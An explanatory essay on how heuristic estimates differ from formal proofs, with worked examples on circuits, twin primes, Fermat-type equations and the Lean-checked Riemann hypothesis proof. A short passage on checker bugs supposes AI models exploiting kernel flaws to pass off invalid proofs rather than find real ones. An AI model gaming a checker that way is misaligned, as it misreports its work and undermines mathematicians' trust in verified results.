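# Defeasible Estimates and Formal Proofs: What Each Can Establish

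## What are a defeasible estimate and a formal proof?

A defeasible estimate is a best guess at a quantity or a probability. The reasoner deduces it from whatever structure they have noticed so far, and revises it when someone points out a consideration they missed. A formal proof is a finite chain of steps that leads from stated axioms to a conclusion by fixed rules, each step simple enough for a computer to check. In both cases, the reasoner works from the exact definition of a thing (a set of numbers, a circuit, a box of gas) to facts about it. The two differ most when the work is unfinished, because an incomplete estimate still gives a number, possibly a bad one, while an incomplete proof doesn't settle whether its statement is true.

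People rely on such estimates mostly where proofs are very hard to find. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask how quickly the temperature in a simulated room would change if someone opened the window. The simulation follows exact rules, so the question has an exact answer, but proving anything useful about it would be extremely difficult. One can still get a plausible rate by treating the velocities of different air molecules as unrelated. This assumption is only a default, and it would fail if the molecules moved together in some way nobody had noticed.

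### Axioms, proofs and checkers

An axiom is a statement that a system of reasoning takes as given. An inference rule permits one kind of step, such as concluding a = c from a = b and b = c. In *Formal Proof* (2008), Thomas Hales uses the sum 1 + 1 = 2 to illustrate how detailed such reasoning is. S(n) denotes the successor of n, the next number up. By definition 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(1), and two clauses define addition: a + 0 = a, and a + S(b) = S(a + b). Each step of the calculation then follows from one of these definitions: 1 + 1 = 1 + S(0) = S(1 + 0) = S(1) = 2.

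Most published proofs are informal. *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022) gives a practical definition of a proof as "a sequence of arguments that convinces an educated reader". Mathematicians skip routine steps and trust that they could fill them in on request, down to the axioms. A formal proof includes every step. Hales gives the example of showing that a graph is planar, which means that it can be drawn without any edges crossing. An ordinary proof may present the drawing, but a formal proof has to replace it with an argument.

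Formal proofs of all but trivial theorems have so many steps that people leave the checking to a program. The program, called a proof checker, takes a statement and a purported proof and tests every step against the rules. People usually prepare the proof script in a proof assistant, a kind of interactive software that Hales (2014) surveys in *Developments in Formal Proofs*. The list of rules can be short. HOL Light, which Hales singles out for its simple design, has ten inference rules and three mathematical axioms. Roughly, the axioms are that two functions are equal if they have the same value on every input, that an infinite collection exists, and that one can pick out an object with a given property whenever there is one. The program can build a theorem only from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems.

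Deduction of this sort is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, if Γ ⊨ p then Γ ∪ Δ ⊨ p, where Γ and Δ are any sets of statements and ⊨ means "has as a logical consequence". This holds because a conclusion follows from some premises when it is true in every possible situation in which all of them are true. An extra premise can only rule out some of those situations, and the conclusion is still true in the rest. For example, if n is divisible by 6, it follows that n is even. This still follows if we learn that n is also a perfect square, or that a respected colleague thinks n is odd. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject the premise as well.

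### Reasons that further information can defeat

Most everyday reasoning lacks this property. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock describes someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, and concludes that all swans are white. Then they see a black swan in Australia. They have to give up the conclusion even though every premise is still true, since the swans they saw earlier were white.

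Reasoning is defeasible when it gives its conclusion real support that further information can remove. The word comes from law, where H. L. A. Hart applied it to contracts in the late 1940s. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* explains, an agreement can have all the ingredients of a contract and still be void because of fraud. Roderick Chisholm brought the term into the theory of knowledge in the 1950s. Around 1980, researchers in artificial intelligence, largely unaware of the philosophers' work, built formal systems for the same kind of reasoning, including default logic.

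In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock (1994) distinguishes conclusive reasons, which logically entail their conclusions, from prima facie reasons, which create a presumption in favour of them. That a thing looks red is a prima facie reason to believe that it is red. Pollock calls anything that overturns this presumption a defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false, as a black swan is for the conclusion that all swans are white. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the prima facie reason supports the conclusion, and it leaves open whether the conclusion is true.

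Suppose the thing that looks red is under red lamps, which can make things look red when they are not. Anyone who learns this should stop inferring its colour from how it looks. But they have gained no reason to think it is some other colour, because, as *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (Pollock, 2001) notes, "red objects look red in red light too".

Defeaters can themselves be defeated. In another of Pollock's examples, an ornithologist, Herbert, says that not all swans are white, which rebuts the generalisation, drawn from the swans seen so far, that all swans are white. Then Simon, whom everyone trusts, reports that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's report undercuts Herbert's testimony without giving any evidence about the colour of swans, so the original argument stands again. What a person ought to believe therefore depends on all the available arguments, and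 it can change back and forth as more are added.

### What a checker and an estimator return

Christiano and colleagues explain the contrast using two programs. One is a proof checker, which takes a statement and a purported proof and returns "true" if the argument proves the statement, "false" if it disproves it, and a question mark otherwise. The question mark means only that this argument doesn't settle whether the statement is true, and the checker returns it both for a proof with one step missing and for complete nonsense.

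The other program is a heuristic estimator, which is still hypothetical in its intended general form. It takes a quantity and a set of heuristic arguments, which combine valid deduction with default assumptions where nothing is known. It always returns a number, even when the set is empty. It takes a set because no single heuristic argument settles the matter. If Alice has a reason to think a statement is true and Bob has a reason to think it is false, the estimator must combine the two reasons into one best guess. A checker doesn't have to combine arguments, because one valid proof is enough.

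Estimation also differs here from the philosophers' account of belief. According to Pollock, if one reliable friend says that it is raining and another says that it is not, a person should believe neither. An estimator must give a number, so the closest it can come to withholding judgment is a noncommittal figure such as 1/2. Someone who sees only that figure cannot tell whether it reflects ignorance or a good argument that the chances are even.

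### Three random bits

An example small enough to work out by hand shows both kinds of reasoning. We toss three fair coins, record the results as z1, z2 and z3, each 0 or 1, and compute (z1 OR z2) XOR (z2 OR z3). An OR gives 1 when at least one of its inputs is 1, and an XOR gives 1 when its inputs differ. We want to know how likely the output is to be 1.

Before anyone has offered an argument about a circuit, a reasonable default estimate is 1/2, the figure Wu (2025) uses in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*. Looking at the circuit's parts gives a better estimate. Each OR is 0 only when both of its bits are 0, so it is 1 with probability 3/4. The output is 1 when exactly one OR is 1. Nothing so far relates the two ORs, so the default is to treat them as independent, which gives 3/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8.

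Then someone notices that z2 feeds both ORs. On its own this observation is an undercutting defeater. It takes away the licence to multiply, and leaves open whether the true value is higher than 3/8, lower, or by luck the same. Getting a new number means putting the shared bit to use:

- If z2 is 1, both ORs are 1 and the output is 0.
- If z2 is 0, the ORs reduce to z1 and z3, which differ half the time.

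Each case has probability 1/2, so the estimate becomes 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. This does rebut the earlier answer, because it is a reason to believe a different one. Pollock calls the general pattern subproperty defeat. An inference from a probability fails when we know something more about the case and the probability given that extra knowledge is different. Here the second OR is 0 with probability 1/4, but if the first OR is 0, then z2 must be 0, and the probability that the second OR is 0 rises to 1/2.

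A proof can take the dullest route and go through every input:

| z1 | z2 | z3 | z1 OR z2 | z2 OR z3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 on two of the eight equally likely inputs, so the probability is exactly 1/4, and nothing we notice about the circuit later can change that.

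The argument that split on z2 is also a proof, because the only independence it uses is that of the coins, which the problem stipulates. Wu counts constructive proofs as the special case of deduced estimates in which every step is logically sound. In this example, the estimate became a proof once it no longer relied on any default assumption.

The default estimate also depends on how the problem is written. Christiano and colleagues work through a slightly larger circuit that outputs 1 on the same two inputs. Assuming independence at every gate, they get 30/64, or about 0.47, compared with 3/8 for the circuit above. The two circuits compute the same function, so a proof must give 1/4 for both.

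### Deducing and sampling

One can also find the answer by sampling, which means running the circuit on random inputs and counting how often it outputs 1. In 1,000 runs the output will be 1 about 250 times, and in roughly 95 out of 100 such experiments the count will fall between 223 and 277. A count in that range is enough to rule out 3/8, which would give about 375. Sampling cannot overlook the shared bit as the first estimate did, because the correlation affects every run. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues grant that a thousand samples can be much more convincing than a heuristic argument.

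Someone who counts outputs uses the runs they have seen to predict the ones they haven't. They learn that something makes 1s uncommon, without finding z2. They would get the same count if the circuit's wiring were scrambled beyond recognition but its behaviour preserved, whereas deducing the estimate requires knowing the wiring. Christiano and colleagues call reasoning from samples inductive and reasoning from the wiring deductive, but concede that they cannot define the distinction formally.

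Sampling and deductive estimation can give different estimates from the same observation. If the circuit is run once, on the input (1, 0, 0), and outputs 1, sampling puts the probability at 1. A deductive estimator that began at 3/8 replaces its guess for that one input with the known output, so its estimate becomes (1 + 7 × 3/8)/8 = 29/64, about 0.45. After the circuit has been run on every input except (1, 1, 1), the deductive estimate is (2 + 3/8)/8 = 19/64, about 0.30. A checker would still return "not shown" for the statement that the probability is exactly 1/4. Running the eighth input brings the estimate to 1/4 and completes the proof.

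With more bits, the two methods can give very different estimates. *Competing with sampling* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues also wrote their paper, considers a function of n bits for which a simple argument suggests an average output of 0. Suppose someone tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling now gives an estimate of 1, while the deductive estimate is 100/2ⁿ, which is practically 0 for large n, because no known structure connects those hundred inputs to the others. The sampling estimate is clearly the better bet here. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic reasoning to use both kinds of inference. They isolate the deductive kind partly because they think researchers have done less to formalise it.

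Running the circuit on a fixed, random-looking list of inputs can give as good an estimate as running it on random inputs. Wu still classes this estimate as inductive, even though no chance is involved, because it generalises from cases without explaining them.

Deduction has the advantage when an event is very rare. The Alignment Research Center imagines an output that is 1 only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Multiplying these gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ that the output is 1. Measuring that directly would take around 10¹⁸ runs, while about three million are enough to estimate the three conditions separately and multiply. This shortcut works only if the conditions are independent. If two of them nearly always occurred together, the true probability would be close to 10⁻¹², and the product would be too small by a factor of a million.

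## How is a best-guess estimate built and corrected?

In the three-coin circuit, multiplying the probabilities of the two ORs followed a general rule, which Christiano and colleagues call the presumption of independence. Suppose someone can estimate the probabilities of two events, A and B, but knows nothing about how one bears on the other. The rule is to guess that

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B)

and to revise the guess if a relation turns up.

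The rule also covers quantities that can take many values. The default estimate is E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y], where E[X] is the expected value of X, meaning its average over the possibilities. The version for events is the special case in which X is 1 if A happens and 0 if it doesn't, and Y is defined the same way for B. The difference between the two sides, E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], is called the covariance of X and Y. It is positive if X and Y tend to be large together, and negative if one tends to be large when the other is small. The presumption of independence therefore amounts to guessing that the covariance is zero. Christiano and colleagues think this guess is almost inevitable for anyone who has to name a number, because someone who knows nothing about the covariance has no reason to prefer a positive guess to a negative one.

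The following example is adapted from *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024). The task is to estimate the product of the sixth digit after the decimal point in √101 and the sixth in √102, before computing either root. Each digit could be anything from 0 to 9, with an average of 4.5, so the default estimate is 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25. Computing √101 = 10.049875… changes the estimate to 5 × 4.5 = 22.5. Computing √102 = 10.099504… then gives the exact product, 5 × 4 = 20. Both digits were fixed all along, and the averages only described what the reasoner had yet to find out. The first computation moved the estimate further from the true product, even though it was valid.

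The mathematician Terence Tao described the same practice in a 2012 blog post on the ABC conjecture, a problem about the prime factors of three numbers with a + b = c. His "basic heuristic" is to expect events to behave as if they were independent when there is no obvious reason for a strong correlation between them. When there is an obvious correlation but no other suspected one, his "advanced heuristic" is to treat the events as independent after fixing whatever causes the correlation. The circuit needed the advanced heuristic because the shared bit z2 correlated the two ORs. With z2 fixed, the ORs depended on different coins.

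### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, or 17 and 19. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many such pairs. An estimate of how many lie below a large number N starts from the prime number theorem, which has been proved. It implies that a random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. For N = 1,000,000, this is about 1/13.8, or roughly 7%.

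The same probability applies to x + 2. Calculating the probability that x and x + 2 are both prime is very difficult, so by default we multiply the two probabilities, which gives 1/(ln N)². There are N values of x, so we should expect about N/(ln N)² twin primes. Below one million, the estimate is 5,239.

Getting from this count to the conjecture requires using the presumption a second time. N/(ln N)² grows without limit as N does, so if each pair's chance of being prime is independent of every other pair's, infinitely many pairs are prime with probability 1. This probability is calculated within the assumptions and doesn't account for the chance that they are mistaken.

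### Correcting for small primes

The numbers x and x + 2 are either both odd or both even, so Tao's advanced heuristic fixes whether x is odd before multiplying the probabilities. Half of all numbers are odd, and so is every prime except 2, so a random odd number is prime with probability 2/ln N. If x is odd, the default estimate for the probability that both are prime is therefore 4/(ln N)². Multiplying by the 1/2 chance that x is odd gives 2/(ln N)², twice the original estimate.

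Divisibility by 3 pushes the other way. Two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. But among any three consecutive values of x, one makes x a multiple of 3 and a different one makes x + 2 a multiple of 3. Only one value in three is left, so the estimate needs multiplying by 1/3 ÷ 4/9 = 3/4. Caldwell (2021), in *An Amazing Prime Heuristic*, makes the same correction for every prime. For an odd prime p, the factor is

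(1 − 2/p) ÷ (1 − 1/p)² = p(p − 2)/(p − 1)².

The factors soon get close to 1, so the product settles down quickly:

| Prime | Factor | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 15/16 | 1.406 |
| 7 | 35/36 | 1.367 |
| 11 | 99/100 | 1.354 |
| All primes | | 1.3203… |

Mathematicians write the final value as 2C₂, where C₂ = 0.66016… is the twin prime constant. The improved estimate is 2C₂N/(ln N)². Multiplying the factors also assumes that remainders on division by different primes are independent. This is a guess for all primes at once, but it is exactly true for any finite list of primes over a run of consecutive numbers as long as the product of those primes. Among 15 consecutive numbers, for example, every combination of remainders on division by 3 and by 5 occurs once.

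G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood conjectured this formula in 1923 (*Some history about Twin Prime Conjecture*, 2012). They reached it by a much more complicated method, so the formula doesn't depend on this one argument.

One inaccuracy remains. Primes are more common among small numbers, and 1/ln N is their density only near N. It is better to use the density at each x and add up the results, which means replacing N/(ln N)² with the integral of 1/(ln x)² from 2 to N. Caldwell compares the corrected estimates with the true count, and the two uncorrected ones are easy to work out from the same formulas:

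| Estimate of the twin primes below 1,000,000 | Pairs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| N/(ln N)² | 5,239 | −36% |
| Integral of 1/(ln x)² | 6,247 | −24% |
| 2C₂N/(ln N)² | 6,917 | −15% |
| 2C₂ × integral of 1/(ln x)² | 8,248 | +1% |
| True count | 8,169 | |

The estimate needs both improvements, which together leave it 79 pairs too high. Below 10¹⁵ there are about 1.18 trillion twin prime pairs, and in Caldwell's table the integral differs from the true count by less than one part in a million.

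The derivation of the constant 1.32 uses no counts of twin primes, so the constant is not fitted to the data. The same method gives different constants for other gaps. For a gap of 6, the numbers x and x + 6 leave the same remainder on division by 3, so the probability that neither is a multiple of 3 is 2/3, and the factor for 3 is 3/2 instead of 3/4. The other factors stay the same, so primes that differ by 6 should be twice as common as twin primes. Caldwell predicts 16,491 such pairs below one million, and the actual number is 16,386.

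Much less has been proved. Sieve methods, which count the numbers left after striking out multiples of small primes, give an upper limit on the number of twin primes up to N. Caldwell puts this limit at 3.5 times the conjectured figure for large enough N. Nobody has found a way to turn this into a lower limit, so whether there are infinitely many twin primes remains unproved.

In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other, and an online collaboration cut this distance to 246 the next year. In August 2026 Julia Stadlmann reduced it to 240 without AI, as theHigherGeometer (2026) noted on Mathstodon, and within days AI-assisted work had brought it down to 186. 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, reports that Weijie Su, the OpenAI researcher who announced the 186, still considers a proof of the twin prime conjecture, which would reduce the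 distance to 2, far off. Sieves run into a structural obstacle before they reach 2, and finer calculation alone won't remove it. The conjecture was still open in early December 2026, although by then AI had helped to solve dozens of other open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*).

### Neighbouring numbers

The crude argument gives the same estimate for pairs (x, x + 1). Each number is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so we should expect N/(ln N)² pairs in which both numbers are prime, or 5,239 below one million. The expected number grows without limit as N increases, and the argument gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many such pairs.

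The only consecutive integers that are both prime are 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbours is even and 2 is the only even prime. The small-prime correction would have accounted for this. Two unrelated numbers are both odd with probability 1/4, while x and x + 1 are both odd with probability 0, so the factor for the prime 2 is 0, compared with 2 for twin primes. This makes the whole product 0, whatever the factors for the other primes are.

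Caldwell gives another case, numbers of the form 3ⁿ − 1. A number of that size is prime with probability about 1/(n ln 3). The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so the crude argument again leads us to expect infinitely many primes. But 3ⁿ − 1 is always even, so the only prime of this form is 2, when n = 1.

These mistakes are easy to spot because everyone knows about odd and even numbers. They can't be detected from the crude calculation alone, which runs exactly as it does for twin primes. The twin prime estimate is more trustworthy because many people have looked hard for further relations and the corrected figure agrees with the counts. Christiano and colleagues say that any significant revision to the estimate would be a major surprise in number theory.

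### A random stand-in for the primes

In 1936 Harald Cramér proposed a way of making all these default assumptions at once. He put each whole number n from 3 upwards into a random set with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others. Such a set is about as dense as the primes. One can prove that it almost certainly has some property, and then guess that the primes have that property too.

A Cramér set almost certainly contains infinitely many pairs that differ by 2. On average, about 6,247 of these pairs are below one million, which is the table's figure for the integral without the constant. *On the Twin Prime Conjecture* (2019) explains the conjectured count by starting from this model and then correcting for the fact that large primes are never multiples of small ones.

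The model is convenient because the rest of the argument is ordinary, rigorous probability. But it ignores arithmetic. About half the members of a Cramér set are even, and roughly the same number of pairs differ by each small gap. Among the actual primes below one million, one pair differs by 1, 8,169 differ by 2, and 16,386 differ by 6. Users of the model have to judge which questions it suits and which corrections it needs, and Christiano and colleagues point out that this judgment is informal. Mathematicians have since found subtler questions on which the model fails.

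### Fermat's equation with fourth powers

Fermat's last theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. In 1971, Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam applied Cramér's approach to it, replacing the perfect nth powers with a random set of similar density. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, but Christiano and colleagues work through a similar estimate as if no proof existed, and then correct it one consideration at a time.

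Take n = 4 and let a be the larger of the two numbers on the left. Then a⁴ + b⁴ lies somewhere above a⁴ and no higher than 2a⁴, a range that contains a⁴ whole numbers. Exactly a of those have the form a⁴ + b⁴, one for each b. About 0.19a of them are fourth powers. If the two groups have nothing to do with each other, the expected number of members in common is the product of their sizes divided by the size of the range:

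a × 0.19a ÷ a⁴ = 0.19/a².

These terms shrink fast enough that their sum over all a is finite. With the number of fourth powers in each range rounded down to a whole number, the chance of any solution comes to 2.8%.

We can check some of this directly. The smallest a with a fourth power in its range is 6, and it contributes about 0.5 percentage points. The only fourth power between 6⁴ = 1,296 and twice that is 7⁴ = 2,401. The difference, 2,401 − 1,296 = 1,105, is not a fourth power, because it lies between 5⁴ = 625 and 6⁴ = 1,296. Ruling out this case lowers the estimate to 2.3%.

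The calculation also treated each value of a as a separate chance, but the values are related, because multiplying a, b and c in any solution by the same whole number gives another solution. To find out whether any solutions exist, it is enough to look for one that isn't a multiple of a smaller one, which means that a and b have no common factor. About 61% of pairs of numbers (6/π²) have no common factor, and this correction lowers the estimate to 1.4%.

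The two groups are also spread unevenly. Most fourth powers b⁴ are small compared with a⁴, so the sums a⁴ + b⁴ cluster towards the bottom of the range, where fourth powers are also somewhat denser. This makes a coincidence about 18% more likely and raises the estimate to 1.7%.

Remainders on division by 5 also affect the estimate. A fourth power leaves a remainder of 1, or of 0 if the number being raised is a multiple of 5. If a is not a multiple of 5, then a⁴ + b⁴ usually leaves a remainder of 2, which no fourth power can match. If a is a multiple of 5, then b isn't, because they have no common factor, so a⁴ + b⁴ leaves a remainder of 1 and c⁴ must too. Coincidences are therefore less likely when a is not a multiple of 5, which is the more common case, and much more likely when it is. Overall, they become 4/3 times as likely, which raises the estimate to 2.2%. Other divisors require similar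 adjustments, some up and some down.

After four corrections, the estimate is still close to where it began, and none of them made a solution look likely. Checking more small cases would change the estimate much more, because most of the remaining probability belongs to small values of a. Christiano and colleagues say that a modest number of checks raises the probability of there being no solution to 99.99%. Fermat's seventeenth-century proof for n = 4 confirms that there is no solution.

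### Cubes

For n = 3, the expected number of solutions for each a shrinks only like 1/a, so the sum over all a is infinite and the estimated probability that a solution exists is 1. But the sum grows so slowly that we should expect only about one solution with numbers up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million.

A search up to a million finds no solutions. If the estimate were sound, the chance of this would be about e⁻³, or 5%, which casts doubt on the estimate but doesn't refute it. Multiples of solutions are also solutions, but accounting for this only reduces the expected number by the same factor of 0.61, and 0.61 times an infinite sum is still infinite.

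A less obvious relation is much more damaging. Suppose that a³ + b³ = c³, and write A for a³ and B for b³. Then

(A³ + 6A²B + 3AB² − B³)³ + (−A³ + 3A²B + 6AB² + B³)³ = (3abc(A² + AB + B²))³.

Expanding both sides and replacing c³ with A + B confirms the identity. It turns any solution into a much larger one, after moving a negative cube to the other side if necessary. The new solution gives a third in the same way, and so on. Solutions at different sizes are therefore not separate chances, so we can no longer justify adding up their probabilities as if they were.

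In Pollock's terms, the identity so far only undercuts the argument that there must be a solution. Further analysis rebuts that argument by showing that every large solution comes from a smaller one through this identity, so if there are no small solutions, there are none of any size. Small cases are easy to check and contain no solutions, so the probability falls from 1 to 0. The argument is now a proof for n = 3. It was far easier to find than a proof of Fermat's last theorem for every n, and mathematicians found it centuries earlier, though Christiano and colleagues still call the identity "extremely non-trivial".

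### Euler's quartic equation

In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a similar equation, a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, has no solution in positive whole numbers either. The estimate is almost the same as for cubes. If a is the largest number on the left, the number of possible choices of b and c is proportional to a². The gap between fourth powers near the sum is roughly proportional to a³. The expected number of solutions for each a is therefore proportional to a²/a³ = 1/a, so we should expect infinitely many solutions, spaced very far apart.

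This time the estimate was right. Noam Elkies found solutions in 1988, more than two centuries after Euler's conjecture, and showed that there are infinitely many. Roger Frye then found the smallest with a computer search:

95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

Someone who had only the two crude calculations and a failed search for solutions to each equation would have had no good reason to treat the equations differently. A hidden relation among cubes rules out every solution to the cubic equation, but the quartic equation has no such relation. Christiano and colleagues consider the cubic equation unusual and think that a crude estimate of very few solutions is usually correct, though one example on each side is not enough to show that.

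### The shared procedure

The work in all these cases follows the same steps:

1. Express the quantity in terms of simpler parts whose frequencies are known, such as the density of primes or the number of fourth powers in a range.
2. Combine the parts as if they were independent. This gives the first estimate.
3. Look for a relation between the parts, such as a small prime that divides one of them or a way of turning one solution into another.
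4. Split the problem into cases according to that relation, and presume independence again within each case. If the relation ties whole families of solutions together, count the families instead of their members.
5. Go back to step 3 until nobody can find another relation that would change the answer by much.

Step 3 is the hard part because the reasoner has no rule for where to look. Step 4 is often routine once someone has pointed out the relation, as with the factors for 3 and 5, but for cubes it took a proof.

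In some problems it is clear when the work is complete. The three-coin circuit has only eight inputs, and once someone has run them all, no default values are left to replace. Nobody has a comparable list of the relations that might affect the twin prime estimate, so however many a reasoner has taken into account, someone may still find another.

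## What does a proof give that a high probability does not?

If someone proved the twin prime conjecture, nobody would have to keep looking for relations among the primes that the estimate had missed. Any relation that made twin primes run out would contradict the axioms, so the proof would rule out every such relation without having to list them.

A proof holds for every case its statement covers, but it establishes only that statement. The proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 246 of each other applies to arbitrarily large primes, yet it doesn't settle whether infinitely many pairs differ by 2.

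It also makes no difference who wrote a formal proof, or why, because a checker applies the same rules to every step. With most arguments, a reader has to consider whether the author is competent or has left out something inconvenient. Agreement among reviewers is a weaker guarantee than a formal proof. In *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), an algebra paper produced with the help of AI, several independent AI reviews missed gaps in the arguments for two of the cases. The gaps were discovered when the author had an AI model, GPT-5.6-Sol, rewrite the proofs in Lean, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. The model then repaired the gaps.

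### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is first defined as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which has a finite value when s is a complex number with real part greater than 1. Mathematicians extend the function to every other complex number except 1. It equals 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If he was right, the integral of 1/ln x from 2 to N gives the number of primes up to N with an error not much larger than √N.

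The evidence for the Riemann hypothesis is strong. By 2004 Xavier Gourdon and Patrick Demichel had checked that it holds for the first ten trillion nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, and a heuristic argument that compares the primes to a random walk also supports it. Neither could rule out an exception among the zeros not yet checked.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. It came as 17 million lines of Lean. Reading one line per second without a break would take more than six months, but the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for doing so:

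1. The statement is right. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles, which means that Lean can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people tried this and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.
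4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. They worked on an exported copy that contained only the raw proof, so hidden code in the original files could not interfere.

These tests come from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post that appeared eight days before the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already announced the statement, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

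The number theorist Michael Rubinstein repeated the checks on the University of Waterloo's servers. Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the code proves five theorems. They include a generalised hypothesis about Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that help mathematicians study the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, …. Rubinstein scanned the files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

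*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists these three axioms. The first, roughly, makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second is the axiom of choice, which is used to pick out objects, as it is in HOL Light. The third lets us treat related objects as one, as we do when we count 1/2 and 2/4 as the same fraction.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same five statements. Rubinstein ran it through six checkers, and all accepted it.

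### Building on proved results

Anyone can now use the Riemann hypothesis in a further proof as if it were an axiom. If the new steps are valid, the new conclusion is as secure as the old one. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems that people can reuse in this way.

Many claims can be unlikely to all be true even when each one is highly probable. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis depends on 1,484,729 Lean declarations (definitions and theorems). If each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them were right would be about 23%. Deduction avoids this loss because valid steps from true premises always lead to a true conclusion, however many steps there are.

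Mathematicians had proved many theorems on the condition that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Alpöge's proof removed that condition from all of them without requiring any changes to their arguments. A stronger heuristic case would have made the theorems' conclusions more likely, but they would still have depended on an unproved assumption.

### Errors in the checker

All this assumes that the checker works. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel, the part of the program that checks proofs, accepted the "disproof", and so did nanoda, a separate checker.

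The disproof was invalid. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) traces it to two unrelated bugs, one in the kernel and one in a week-old version of nanoda. Kiran Gopinathan used the kernel bug to write a short proof of a contradiction, from which one can derive any statement. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubts that a second checker is worth the trouble, because he has never heard of one catching an error that the main kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that a search with a specialised AI had found further mistakes in the kernel, and that nanoda, a second checker, caught all of them. These mistakes were found by deliberately looking for bugs, so they don't show that a second checker has ever saved mathematicians from believing a false theorem.

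The developers have since proved that a new checker, con-leche, cannot accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026) acknowledges in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that this doesn't remove every doubt. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, and the software that turns con-leche into a working program could have bugs. The developers therefore made a second version in another programming language, and both versions accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

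Bugs of this kind would be more worrying if AI models exploited them to avoid finding real proofs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not yet seen a model try this without being asked.

Even a formal proof leaves a small chance of error, but most of that chance comes from a few programs that are used for every theorem. When someone finds a bug in one of them, the developers can fix it and anyone can recheck the old proofs.

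### The formal statement and the intended claim

A checker only verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement. People can easily write a statement that doesn't express what they meant. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) documents an example from Google DeepMind's collection of mathematical problems in Lean. A contributor wanted to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as x² + 3x + 5. The definition required the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every natural number i. But in Lean a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and all coefficients beyond its degree are 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial satisfied the definition.

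With this definition, someone could prove almost anything about "all polynomials with odd coefficients", because no polynomial met it. The proof would be correct, and every checker would accept it. The corrected definition requires odd coefficients only up to the polynomial's degree.

Contributors to the collection have fixed 291 faulty statements. Some of the statements left out a condition in the original problem, and others reproduced a mistake in the source. Trying to prove the statements helps to find these faults, because an open problem that turns out to have a trivial solution has often been translated incorrectly.

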